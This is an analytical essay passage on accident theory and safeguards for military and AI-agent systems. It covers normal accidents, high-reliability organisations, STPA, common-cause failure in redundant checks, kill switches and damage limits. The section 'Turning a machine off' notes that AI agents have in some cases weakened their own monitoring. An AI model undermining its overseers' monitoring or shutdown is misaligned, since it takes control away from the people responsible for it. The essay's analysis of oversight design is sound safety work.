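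Each fault was easy to prevent, but nobody could have checked every combination in advance. A plant with 1,000 parts that can fail has about 500,000 possible pairs of failures and 166 million sets of three. Perrow calls a system complex if its parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't readily see or understand.

People can often recover from unexpected failures if they have time. In a tightly coupled system they don't have time, because each failure quickly sets off the next. The operators at Three Mile Island took eight minutes to discover a closed valve, in a control room with about 2,000 alarms.

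Perrow's last premise is that the remedies conflict. The people on the spot need freedom to investigate and improvise when interactions are unforeseen, but tight coupling requires them to carry out rehearsed instructions at once, which calls for central control. Adding safety devices does not easily solve the problem, since each one brings new parts and new interactions.

| System | Examples | How Perrow would run it |
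|---|---|---|
| Simple and loosely coupled | Post offices, most factories | Either way works |
| Simple and tightly coupled | Dams, railways | Central control |
| Complex and loosely coupled | Universities, research firms | Local freedom |
| Complex and tightly coupled | Nuclear plants, aircraft, nuclear weapons | Needs both at once, which he thought impossible |

AI agents that hand work to one another belong in the bottom row, because designers can't list all their interactions and people can't keep up with them. Perrow wrote that people have three choices with such systems: accept their risks, close them down or "radically redesign" them. He wanted to abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

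Calling a disaster "inevitable" is a weaker claim than it sounds, because anything with a fixed chance of happening each year will happen eventually. A system with a one in ten chance of disaster each year has about a 98.5% chance of one within 40 years, while a system with a yearly chance of one in 10,000 has about a 0.4% chance. Perrow's argument applies to both systems but doesn't include a rate for either, so it leaves open how far a good organisation can lower the risk.

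Scharre treats both Patriot shootdowns of 2003 as normal accidents. That fits the second well, since it began with radar interference that nobody expected, but it fits the first, of a Tornado, less well. The Defense Science Board said the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly in many training exercises, and it was puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem. A better organisation could have dealt with this known fault.

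### What researchers found on aircraft carriers

*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) reported on flight operations aboard US aircraft carriers. The researchers were also studying air traffic control and the electricity grid run by the Californian company PG&E. All three ran complex, tightly coupled technology with very few serious accidents, and the researchers called them high-reliability organisations.

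One of their examples was the arresting gear, the cables that stop a landing jet. Before each landing, teams in separate compartments set four engines by hand for the aircraft's weight and speed. Up to a dozen people listened in, and two other stations repeated the settings. By April 1987 the carrier Enterprise had handled 250,000 such landings, with about a million settings, and had no record of losing an aircraft because of a wrong one. For the whole fleet, the researchers estimated one uncorrected error with serious consequences per million settings.

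The carriers also seemed to do what Perrow thought impossible. On paper they had a steep hierarchy, but during flight operations even the lowest-ranked sailor on deck had a duty to stop everything if they saw a danger. Nobody punished sailors for false alarms. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes the general solution as decentralised decisions combined with centralised policy and culture. People can act alone without working against each other because they have learned the same goals and habits.

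Avoiding catastrophic failure takes constant training, especially on an aircraft carrier, where almost the whole crew changed about every 40 months. When the Navy cut one carrier's preparation by two weeks to save money, the researchers saw the risks to people and equipment rise.

Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* reports that the US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015. Organisation can't explain the whole decline, because the Navy also introduced angled decks and better landing aids over those decades.

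### The five practices in a crew with a machine

Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld (1999) reduced the findings to five practices, which the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich summarises in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018). These practices are easiest to picture on a warship where an AI agent maintains the shared view of sea and sky.

"Preoccupation with failure" means studying small errors and treating a quiet period as a sign that nobody is looking hard enough. The crew would log every correction to the agent's labels, even when the error was harmless. After a week without corrections, an officer would re-check a sample. The Patriot force had warnings of this kind before 2003. CNAS notes that batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training.

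A crew that is reluctant to simplify keeps considering more than one explanation. If the agent labels an aircraft hostile, one officer could have the job of arguing that it is an airliner, using the radar data instead of the agent's summary.

"Sensitivity to operations" requires a few people who always know the true state of the system. On each watch, one sailor would keep track of which sensors feed the agent and which have failed. The Gettysburg's watch team lacked this knowledge in 2024.

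To build resilience, crews practise recovering from surprises. An instructor might switch off the agent halfway through an exercise, or plant a false item in its memory, and make the crew rebuild their picture of the situation themselves.

Weick and colleagues called their fifth practice "under-specification of structures", and later writers usually call it deference to expertise. Decisions go to whoever knows most, whatever their rank, and anyone can call a halt. A technician who knows the identification equipment is unreliable could stop an engagement. The agent could help by sending its question straight to that technician.

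Nearly all of this work has to happen before an attack. In the last 15 seconds, nobody has time to argue for another explanation, and the crew can use only what it has already learned and its right to call a halt.

### Dietterich's proposals

Dietterich wants designers to treat the people and the machine as one organisation and make it highly reliable. The machine would watch for anomalies in its own behaviour, the crew's behaviour and the surroundings. It would combine several different models, so that an error in one does less harm, and track what each person is good at. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) makes a related proposal for AI agents.

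In slides from the same period, *What High-Reliability Human Organizations can Teach Us about Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Dietterich gave autonomous AI an A for tracking a situation, a D for explaining anomalies and an F for improvising solutions. Today's agents would deserve much better marks for improvising. Their explanations are harder to grade, because a fluent explanation can persuade a crew even when it is wrong.

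He also argues that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organisation can't become highly reliable. His example is face recognition. In 15 deployments at public events, South Wales police caught 234 wanted people and had 2,451 false alarms, so about 91% of alarms were wrong. A team at an event could manage this by having someone check each alarm, but an officer with a body camera couldn't do that while facing a person who may be armed.

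This test is useful because it can rule out a machine that performs well in the laboratory. But it is hard to decide which organisations pass, because a long record without accidents is weak evidence and an organisation can deteriorate quickly. In 2001 the submarine USS Greeneville surfaced under a Japanese fishing vessel and killed nine people. According to APSF (2003), an anaesthesia safety newsletter, crew members failed to question their captain although their jobs required it, and the culture went from high to low reliability within hours. An organisation's permission to use AI would therefore need regular renewal, like the approval of the AI itself.

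### Should the machine be able to halt the team?

Dietterich proposes that the AI watch the human team for overconfidence, complacency, "bullheadedness" and similar problems, and be able to halt operations. *Robust human organizations* (AIhub, 2019), a later version of his essay, compares this to any crew member's right to call a halt. He describes no experiment in which a machine has done this.

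False halts would be common even with a good monitor. Suppose a team is dangerously losing control of its work in one hour out of 1,000. The monitor detects 90% of those hours and triggers a false halt in 1% of the others. Over 10,000 hours, it would trigger nine justified halts and about 100 false ones. A ship on watch day and night would have a false halt roughly every four days, and only 8% of all halts would be justified.

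That may still be worthwhile if missing a real breakdown is more than about 11 times as harmful as a needless halt. An hour's pause usually does little harm when staff are choosing fixed targets, but a pause during a missile attack could kill a ship's crew. False halts would also tend to happen during attacks, because frightened people who are short of time talk and act differently. An enemy who understood this could jam a ship's communications to confuse the crew and trigger a false halt.

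If the captain can override the machine's halt, an overconfident captain probably will, but if nobody can, the machine is in command. One compromise is to require someone outside the team, such as an officer on another ship, to agree to the override, but only for actions that can wait. In self-defence, the machine could sound a warning without halting the weapons.

It is also doubtful whether a machine can recognise bad judgement, because a confident team looks much the same whether it is right or wrong. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov relied on his own reasoning to reject the output of a new warning system. A monitor that relied on the satellite data might well have classed his decision as headstrong. If the same model both identifies targets and assesses the crew, one error could make it mislabel an aircraft and then treat the officer who disagrees as the problem.

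The proposal is stronger if the machine checks facts instead of judging whether people show hubris. Aboard the Vincennes, software could have compared a sailor's report that the airliner was descending with its recorded altitude, which was rising, and announced the contradiction within seconds.

### Aegis as a model

In *Army of None*, Scharre uses the Aegis community as his main example of a high-reliability organisation that operates an autonomous weapon. According to AIhub, the Navy overhauled its training for Aegis crews after the Vincennes shootdown and adopted many of the practices of such organisations. Crews write and test their own automatic firing rules, so they know what they are switching on. A reader's notes on the book, *Army of none*, add that Aegis drew on SUBSAFE, the submarine safety programme the Navy began after losing the Thresher in 1963. The Navy has not lost a SUBSAFE-certified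 submarine since.

Scharre concludes that a force needs this kind of organisation to use autonomous weapons safely. He describes impressive training, but doesn't compare accident rates before and after the reforms. In 2024 the Gettysburg, also an Aegis ship, shot down an American jet. This was seven days after the strike group entered the Red Sea and hours after its first attack on the Houthis, who struck back earlier than the crew expected, according to The War Zone. The Navy has a code word for suspected friendly fire, "Bittersweet", but Air Force Times reports that commanders saw what was coming too late to use it.

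The same strike group had other accidents on that deployment. Its carrier collided with a merchant ship, and one jet went overboard during an emergency manoeuvre. Another jet fell into the sea because the arresting gear had been assembled wrongly and a cable broke, according to Militarnyi's report on the Navy's investigations. This equipment had impressed the Berkeley researchers in 1987, but they had also warned that the Navy was a "can-do" organisation, reluctant to admit that it was not ready.

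### Sagan's evidence from nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). There had never been an accidental nuclear explosion, so this should have been an easy case for the optimists. In a passage quoted in *High reliability organizations*, he credits them with the plausible belief that good organisations can compensate for "well-known human frailties".

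The archives contained many near misses. One night during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure, probably a bear, that was climbing the fence, and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring made the alarm sound as an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots thought war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway, flashing his lights, and stopped them.

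In another case, a safeguard created a new way for a false alarm to happen. The Air Force kept a bomber flying near its early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so that if the radar went silent, the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had attacked it. In January 1968 a bomber on this duty caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. If the bomber had hit the radar and a bomb had exploded, the radar and the crew would have gone silent at the same time, as they would in an attack. The bombs' design made a nuclear explosion unlikely.

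Sagan argues that backups can make people less careful. If two people each miss 10% of errors independently, 1% of errors get past both. If each relaxes because the other is checking, and so misses 30%, 9% get past both, which is hardly better than the 10% one careful person would miss. He also found that commands often explained near misses away or kept them secret, so others could not learn from them.

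The optimists can reply that people caught the mistakes in time, as they are supposed to in a reliable organisation. The record can't settle the matter, because by the 3/n rule, about 80 years without an accidental nuclear explosion are compatible with a risk of up to 4% a year, or one explosion every 27 years. Sagan's near misses are more informative because they show how people stopped each accident, and nobody had planned for the officer on the runway to intervene.

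### Learning only from success

The Berkeley group studied only organisations that appeared successful. To know whether a practice prevents accidents, researchers also have to study organisations that have accidents. For example, if 80% of reliable organisations hold frequent drills and 80% of unreliable ones do too, drills don't explain the difference in reliability.

Karlene Roberts, one of its members, concedes much of this. In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, she writes that most research in the field still begins by picking organisations that seem reliable. The original studies also covered only parts of larger organisations and knew little of their history, so they may have recorded habits that no longer serve a purpose. She retells a story about an army gun crew in which one man stood aside with his fist clenched each time the gun fired. A First World War veteran explained that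 the man was holding the horses, which the crew no longer had.

Critics cannot prove the theory behind the five practices wrong unless someone rates organisations on the practices first and then counts their accidents. Otherwise, defenders can say of any accident that the organisation had stopped being highly reliable, as they might about the Truman strike group. *Revisiting high-reliability organizing* (2018) adds that researchers have oversimplified the processes that make their recommendations less effective.

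Technology on the carriers also changed slowly enough for crews to master it. Sailors used grease pencils beside sophisticated radars, and adopted new methods only after some unit had shown that they worked. Rochlin and colleagues mention an early attempt to use a computer system called ZOG to help run the carrier Carl Vinson. To work as intended, ZOG would have needed almost complete knowledge of the ship's operations, which probably no single person in the Navy had. An AI agent might pick up more of this knowledge by itself. But if its supplier replaces the underlying model every few months, a crew could lose the sense it had developed of when the agent goes wrong.

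### Leveson's control approach

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks both sides put too much weight on failures of individual parts. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that accidents happen when a system's controls don't keep it within safe limits. This can happen even when every part works. NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because its software registered a jolt from the unfolding legs as a touchdown and shut off the engines. The sensors and the software had both worked as specified.

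In her account, every controller, human or machine, relies on a model of what it controls. The Patriot director who ordered the launchers to ready in 2003 had the wrong model, because he did not realise the battery was in automatic mode. An investigator would then ask why he had no feedback to correct it.

Her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four steps. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. They draw a diagram of who controls what, and what feedback each controller gets. They ask how each order could be unsafe, and then work out why someone or something might give it. For the order to fire an interceptor, the third step might produce:

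| How the order can be unsafe | Example | A rule that could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The crew holds fire against a real missile | The display shows the time left to respond |
| Someone gives it wrongly | The ship fires at a friendly jet | If the identification equipment is down, a second source must confirm the target |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The launchers go to ready before anyone checks the mode | The display warns that "ready" permits firing |
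| It stops too soon or lasts too long | An automatic firing rule stays on as the ship's own aircraft return | The rule expires before the first landing |

Unlike Perrow's theory, which is mostly a warning, STPA gives engineers a method they can apply. Leveson reports that when analysts used it to look for ways the American missile defence system could launch by accident, they found so many that deployment slipped by about six months. This is good evidence that STPA finds hazards, but it is harder to show that it reduces accidents. The method also depends on an accurate diagram of the system, which can become out of date when AI agents connect to new tools and to each other.

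### Recent proposals for mixed teams

Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn (2026), in *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making*, offer six guidelines for people and AI agents who work together under time pressure:

- Anticipation: forecast events and workload, so that the team can act before a rush.
- Adaptive task allocation: let the machine take over routine work as people get busier.
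- Prepared routines: rehearse "plays", like those of a sports team, that everyone can start with one word.
- Adaptable informing and performing: limit information to what a person can absorb, and agree beforehand when the agent may interrupt.
- Trust calibration: have the agent prompt people to question its output.
- Continuous monitoring: track performance, cooperation and stress, and change the plan accordingly.

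The guidelines come from a review of research and two expert workshops, one with 21 participants. Separate evidence supports some parts. For example, Neerincx and colleagues cite a 2010 study in which adaptive task allocation made work more efficient in a realistic command setting. Nobody has yet tested the six guidelines together, and Neerincx and colleagues leave evaluation methods to future research.

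Some of the guidelines also conflict. A team that keeps reallocating tasks may forget who is responsible for what, and prepared routines are meant to prevent that confusion. Prompting people to question the machine takes time they may not have. The paper acknowledges that monitoring stress can conflict with privacy.

"Synthesized Command and Control" is more ambitious and less developed. The first version, in Annett and Giordano's *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025), gave machines more freedom to gather and classify information but required immediate human approval to designate and engage targets. Annett and Giordano accepted that requiring approval would cause some delay, but thought better judgement was worth it. *Losing the Loop* (2026) added five levels of autonomy, mandatory human checkpoints when a situation escalates, and logs that auditors can inspect.

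A month later, in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026), the same two writers called final human approval a solution "as obvious as it is wrong". They argue that earlier automated choices have already narrowed the options by the time a machine requests approval. The criticism is fair and applies to any officer who approves targets from a list compiled by software. The writers want to build the commander's intentions into the software from the start.

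The model uses ideas from signal processing. It divides an agent's behaviour, A(f), into slow components, such as lasting goals, and fast ones, such as reactions to a new threat. A weighting function, W(f), strengthens or weakens each component, as an equaliser adjusts bass and treble. The result, S(f), is what the system actually does, though the article's figure labels S(f) "supervisory constraints".

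The equaliser analogy fails for the decisions that matter most, because a decision such as firing a missile can't be turned down to a tenth like the volume of a note. Speed is also a poor guide to danger, since a fast reaction may save the ship and a slow drift in an agent's goals may kill someone. Annett and Giordano don't explain how an engineer would measure the frequency of a decision or choose the weights. All three pieces are essays, and none reports a simulation or a trial with a crew.

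## Which safeguards limit the damage when person and machine both err?

Even a well-run crew will sometimes approve a machine's mistake. The harm then depends on whether anything else stops the action and how much the machine can do before that happens.

In April 1999, during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, the crew of an American F-15E launched a guided weapon at coordinates where their headquarters expected a Serbian radar. The weapons officer steered it using a live picture from a sensor in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture sharpened and showed what looked like a church steeple, and with three seconds left he steered the weapon into an empty field. Scharre's CNAS report uses the episode to show a person acting as a fail-safe. The officer would probably have hit the church if he had lacked the live picture, a working control link or an empty field within reach.

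### What each safeguard stops

| Safeguard | What it stops | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on area, time, targets and number of actions | An error that would otherwise spread | Real targets outside the limits escape | Someone draws the limits badly |
| Automatic halt | A fault that repeats or speeds up | Time, perhaps during an attack | An enemy triggers it on purpose |
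| Two-person approval | One person's slip or malice | Seconds or minutes, and a second trained person | Both people rely on the same wrong report |
| Independent second system | A fault in one sensor or program | Money, and more real threats missed | One cause disables both systems |
| Deactivation | Whatever the machine has not yet done | A control link that an enemy can attack | The signal comes late or never |
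| Safe state | Further harm after people lose control | The mission | No available condition is safe |

Limits work even if nobody notices a fault, and the GGE on LAWS draft relies on them heavily. Physical limits are the most dependable. A drone with fuel for 20 minutes can't roam for two hours, whatever its software does. A boundary stored in software works only if the drone's position reading is correct, and an enemy can fake satellite navigation signals.

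An automatic halt needs a threshold. Suppose an air defence battery stops after four launches until an officer resets it. This would limit the harm a faulty battery could do, but an enemy who learned the number could use up the limit with four cheap decoys before sending the real missile. The problem is less serious for trading halts, because a needless pause does the market little harm.

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not apply to time-critical defences. These exclusions are sensible, but they exempt the weapons that have the least time to act, so the rule would mostly cover cases in which people could take longer than five seconds anyway. Its main effect would be to require someone to justify each fully autonomous attack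 as an exception.

Two-person approval works best against a person acting alone. American crews who control land-based nuclear missiles must turn their keys simultaneously, at switches too far apart for one officer to reach both. This procedure does not check whether the order rests on a mistake. Checks by several people can also fail together. In 2007 a B-52 bomber flew from North Dakota to Louisiana with six nuclear weapons that its crew did not know were aboard, and ground staff discovered them only the next day.

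A second system helps more if it works differently from the one it checks. In 1979 someone left a training tape in a computer at the American air defence headquarters, and officers at first believed a Soviet attack had begun. Early-warning radars, which the tape could not affect, showed no missiles. The C-RAM system on American bases, which shoots down rockets and mortar rounds, splits its checks between software and a person. The software marks out a no-fire sector around each friendly aircraft, and an operator then confirms that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that the airspace is clear.

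Two systems that must agree before firing also let more real missiles through, about 2% if each fails to recognise 1% for different reasons.

### Why redundancy disappoints

If two checks each miss one error in 100, it is tempting to multiply and conclude that only one error in 10,000 gets past both. That is right only if they miss errors for unrelated reasons. Let p be the share of errors that each check misses, and β the fraction of those misses that come from a common cause. The share that gets past both is then roughly

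βp + [(1 − β)p]²

With p at one in 100 and β at a tenth, the result is about one in 1,000, ten times worse than the simple multiplication suggests. Nearly all of it comes from βp, which further checks of the same kind do not reduce:

| Number of checks | Misses unrelated | A tenth share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 1,000 |

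Adding a third check therefore gains almost nothing. If common causes accounted for a hundredth of the misses instead of a tenth, the chance of both checks failing would fall to about one in 5,000 with only two checks.

The Fukushima plant had 13 backup generators and 30-foot flood walls. In 2011, an earthquake both cut the plant's outside power and sent waves more than 40 feet high over the walls, disabling 12 of the generators. The plant could have survived the loss of outside power alone or a smaller flood. A fourteenth generator in the same low-lying area would probably have flooded too.

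When a person approves a machine's proposals by reading a display that the same machine feeds, β is very high. If wrong data on the display cause half of the person's misses and the other numbers stay the same, one error in 200 gets past both, so the person only halves the machine's error rate. Scharre counts three independent failures in the Patriot shootdown of the British Tornado: the computer's classification, the friend-or-foe equipment and the operator. But these failures were not fully independent. The operator was looking at the computer's label and saw no friendly reply, so the two equipment failures did much to cause the human one.

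Several AI agents built on one model may be even more likely to miss the same errors. If each agent misses one error in 100, and 60% of those misses are common to all of them (β = 0.6), two agents together let through about one error in 166. Adding eight more agents would barely change that figure, yet ten agents in agreement would look like strong evidence to a commander. Nobody has a reliable general value of β for such agents, and it probably varies with the task. A team could estimate it by giving each agent the same set of planted errors separately and counting how often they miss the same ones.

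Checking against different evidence helps more than adding checkers. An officer could telephone the airfield, or a checking agent could use a sensor that the first agent did not use, though both take longer than glancing at the screen.

A single cause can also disable many machines at once. When eight F-22 fighters first flew to the western Pacific, their computers shut down as they crossed the international date line. All eight ran the same software, so none could back up the others. The pilots got back to Hawaii by following their tanker aircraft, which had an older and quite different design.

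### Turning a machine off

AI agents have in some cases weakened their own monitoring, so a shutdown should not depend on the agent's cooperation. An operator can cancel the agent's passwords, block its network connection or cut its power, rather than typing "stop" into its instructions and relying on it to obey. The agent must not be able to change those controls itself.

An agent's permission can also expire, like a captain's automatic firing rule. A separate device could halt the agent unless a person renews its permission every ten minutes. An agent that takes 30 actions a minute could still take 300 after people lose contact, so the interval must be shorter when each action can do more harm. This design also lets an enemy stop the agent by jamming the link used to renew its permission.

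Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has started. Other agents may still be carrying out its instructions, and missiles it has launched will keep flying unless they have their own abort mechanism. Engineers therefore have to trace where the agent's orders go and give people a way to cancel them there.

Hackers can get in through a control link, but Scharre calls cutting it for that reason a strange choice. An enemy could still plant malicious code during maintenance, and the owners would have given up their only means of retaking control.

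### When stopping is dangerous

A car that stops in a live motorway lane avoids hitting anything ahead but may be hit from behind. A following driver at 108 kilometres an hour covers 30 metres a second. With 1.5 seconds to react and firm braking, that driver needs about 120 metres to stop. Around a bend or in fog, the driver may not see the stopped car from that far away.

Engineers distinguish designs that fail safe, meaning they go into a harmless state, from designs that keep working at reduced capacity. When a lift loses power, a spring closes its brake and holds it in place. An airliner can't stop in mid-air, so one with two engines is designed to fly for hours on one. A driverless car could have a second set of brakes and steering, with just enough computing power to reach the hard shoulder at low speed.

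Keeping a system running at reduced capacity is more demanding than shutting it down. It requires spare equipment and adds parts that can interact, which was Perrow's complaint about safety devices. The reduced mode also has to work the first time someone needs it, after years of little use. A simple shutdown is usually the better choice for a reactor or a stock exchange, where stopping is mostly harmless, provided that the reactor still has cooling.

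A ship under missile attack needs defenses that still work if its network fails. In that case, it might lose its long-range missiles but keep a gun with its own radar, such as the Phalanx. The gun protects the ship less well and can still hit a friendly aircraft, but its short range limits how many aircraft it can endanger.

Handing control to a person does not by itself make a system safe. In June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft was flying normally, and the pilots recognised within 11 seconds that they had lost their speed readings. They then misread what the aircraft was doing and stalled it, and all 228 people aboard died.

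Sudden handover from machine to operator is part of the danger. Cowen and Williams describe an uncrewed boat with seaweed around its propeller. The software adds engine power to keep the boat in position, which hides the problem until the engine reaches its limit. They propose "graceful degradation", in which the machine alerts its operator that it is compensating and turns off some of its automation before it reaches the limit. The operator then takes over while the boat is impaired but still under control. This works only if the trouble builds up gradually, and frequent warnings about small adjustments could lead the operator to ignore them.

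Scharre classifies the settings for an armed drone that loses contact with its controllers by how much force it may still use. A drone that fails safe would hold its fire and might fly home. One set to "fail-dangerous" may defend itself but otherwise attacks only targets that people have already approved. One set to "fail-deadly" can also attack new targets that it finds. Americans for Responsible Innovation point out that a lost link is the strongest military argument for autonomy, but also removes the person who could stop a mistake. Scharre suggests keeping a person in a nearby aircraft, who could approve targets over a short-range link that is hard to jam. This keeps human approval but limits range and bandwidth, and puts that person closer to the enemy.

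### How much damage one mistake can do

Scharre argues that the scale of possible damage should limit a machine's authority, as well as its failure rate. By "damage potential" he means the harm a machine could do between going wrong and someone stopping it. It depends on the machine's weapons, speed, range and ammunition, and on how quickly people can intervene. He compares four weapons that attack radars, of which the two drones are hypothetical:

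| Weapon | What a person decides | If it mistakes friendly or civilian objects for radars |
|---|---|---|
| HARM missile, which flies for about four and a half minutes | To fire at a particular radar | It can hit one object, in a small area |
| Harpy, which circles for over two and a half hours | To attack radars somewhere in a wide area | It can hit one object, anywhere in that area |
| Drone that asks for approval | To attack each target it reports | It can hit one object before the person has a chance to stop it |
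| Drone that doesn't ask, and flies for 8 to 24 hours | To send it on patrol | It can keep attacking until it runs out of missiles |

All four could use the same sensor and software and make mistakes at the same rate. A test of that software would give no reason to treat them differently.

He also wants forces to add up the damage potential of every identical machine in use, since a fault in one is probably in all of them. A rough estimate of the wrong strikes on each mission is

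number of machines × chance that each fails × wrong strikes before someone intervenes

Suppose a force sends 500 drones on a mission. Each has a one in 1,000 chance of failing, and a failed drone makes four wrong strikes before anyone stops it. The average is then 500 × 0.001 × 4, or two wrong strikes per mission.

If the failures are unrelated, most missions will have no wrong strikes and some will have four or eight. But if they all come from one software fault, 999 missions in 1,000 will have none, and in the remaining one, all 500 drones will fail and make 2,000 wrong strikes. The average is still two wrong strikes per mission. Better testing could cut the failure rate to one in 10,000, which would make the disaster rarer but no smaller. Making each drone stop for a check after one strike would reduce the disaster to 500 wrong strikes, and also keeping no more than 50 drones in the air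 would reduce it to 50.

A limit on damage also protects against bad estimates of risk. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that people at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle anywhere from one in 100 to one in 100,000 per flight, with working engineers giving the higher figures and managers the lower ones. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. An organisation that grants authority because of a low failure rate may be relying on an estimate as overconfident as the managers'. The number of missiles on a drone, which limits the damage it can do, is much easier to check than a failure rate.

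A battery with few missiles and a compulsory pause does little damage if it goes wrong, but a large attack will overwhelm it. Scharre accepts this trade-off for defensive weapons under human supervision, which he thinks have clear value, but he is much more doubtful about offensive weapons that nobody can stop.

Scharre also claims that people are a natural safeguard, because thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make precisely the same mistake. This is true of slips, but much less so of mistakes that come from shared training or a shared picture of the situation. The Army had taught all its Patriot crews to trust the system, and on the Gettysburg a whole watch team believed that the identification equipment was working. People can still notice a disaster and stop repeating it, and Scharre credits Patriot operators with doing so after two shootdowns in 2003.

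### When rivals' machines meet

In the examples so far, one organisation has controlled the whole system, but when two rivals' machines meet, neither side does. Two navies might, for example, patrol the same strait with uncrewed boats. One navy's boats turn towards any vessel that comes within two miles, and fire if a targeting radar locks onto them. The other navy's boats switch on their targeting radars when a vessel turns towards them. The people who wrote each set of rules see it as self-defence, but together the rules lead to gunfire within seconds of two boats passing. Neither navy could have found this problem in testing, because each keeps its rules secret.

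Something similar can happen even between allies. The day after a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado in 2003, another Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16. The pilot fired at and destroyed the radar, but nobody died.

CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) warns that small accidents could grow into catastrophes before people have time to step in. Human crews in disputed waters can follow an instruction such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", whereas a programmed machine follows its rules even when they no longer make sense. Today's AI agents can interpret such an instruction much better than the systems of 2021 could. But a rival cannot know how they will interpret it, and may assume that whatever they do is deliberate.

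The 2010 flash crash came from trading programs reacting to each other, but an exchange could pause trading for everyone. Scharre points out that in war no outside party can pause the fighting for both sides, so each side has to build in its own halts or agree on them with its enemy.

### Hotlines, encounter rules and agreed limits

A hotline between governments can help after an accident. In September 2026, American and Chinese security experts warned that an AI system could interfere with a nuclear command network or start a military cyber operation, leaving one government minutes to judge whether the other had attacked (AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, 2026). They proposed a hotline for such incidents, a ban on AI interference with nuclear systems, and human control over serious cyberattacks (The Jerusalem Post, *Autonomous AI threats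 leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*).

Later that month the White House said the two governments would set up a channel for incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The dialogue would meet by November, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, describes these steps as voluntary confidence-building measures. They have no enforcement or verification and would not restrain either country's AI.

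A message between rivals is more useful if the side receiving it can check it. When Soviet computers reported American missiles in 1983, Soviet leaders could have called Washington, but the answer would have told them little, because the Americans would have denied an attack whether or not they had launched one. A navy that has lost control of a drone could give its rival something to check by reporting the drone's position and course, and could invite the rival to shoot it down.

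A crisis line also depends on people answering it. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) says China had often rebuffed American efforts to restore military links, apparently because it saw them as a reward for good behaviour. The Institute for Security and Technology is developing CATALINK, a crisis communications system meant to be more resilient. Better equipment can keep a line open, but it can't create a habit of talking. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for the institute, says Washington and Beijing need to form that habit before a crisis.

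Rules for encounters work earlier, by making accidents less likely. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea agreement, which set rules for how their ships and aircraft behaved near each other. It reduced collisions and near-collisions but did not end them, and Soviet warships still bumped American ones in the 1980s. The 2024 CNAS report proposes similar rules for uncrewed craft. The craft would have radio frequencies on which crews could contact them, and a signal that their owners had lost control. Neither side would blind the other's navigation sensors, and armed craft might have to stay out of some areas.

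Each side could see whether a drone had entered a forbidden area or shown the right lights, but could not easily tell whether it was under remote control or acting alone, or what its software would do if someone came too close. The software rules that caused the shooting in the strait example are therefore the hardest to regulate. The field is still small. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS to study an "International Autonomous Incidents Agreement". One participant in a workshop on such measures believed that people spent more hours on the subject that day than in all the time before it.

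Agreed limits can reduce damage even if they fail to prevent a fight. India and China had promised to restrict weapons along their disputed border. In deadly clashes there from 2020, their soldiers fought with fists and clubs instead of guns, which CNAS thinks may have saved lives.

The main objection is that a country that accepts slower machines may lose to one that does not. NDU Press (2017), the US military's academic publisher, warned that opponents might not accept the limits America sets for itself. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, asked how the United States should respond if its rivals' machines made decisions faster, "even if they're bad". The 2021 CNAS report calls the danger an "arms race in speed", in which each side removes people from decisions because it expects the other to do the same.

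The objection is strongest in naval war, where the side that lands the first effective missile attack gains a large advantage. It is weaker against rules on radio frequencies, lights and lost drones, which barely slow operations. A faster machine may also be no advantage if its owners skipped tests to field it first, since it may attack their own forces. Some states also have less to fear from waiting. *Artificial intelligence and the future of strategic stability* argues that countries confident they could retaliate after a nuclear attack have less reason to take dangerous risks with AI in nuclear forces.

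None of these safeguards would hold back a government that believed it was about to be attacked. The 2024 CNAS report predicts that countries would abandon limits on lethal autonomy in a large war, and it proposes letting either country exempt its uncrewed systems from the rules at any time. The only rule without this exemption is a promise not to put nuclear weapons on those systems, which neither side could readily verify.
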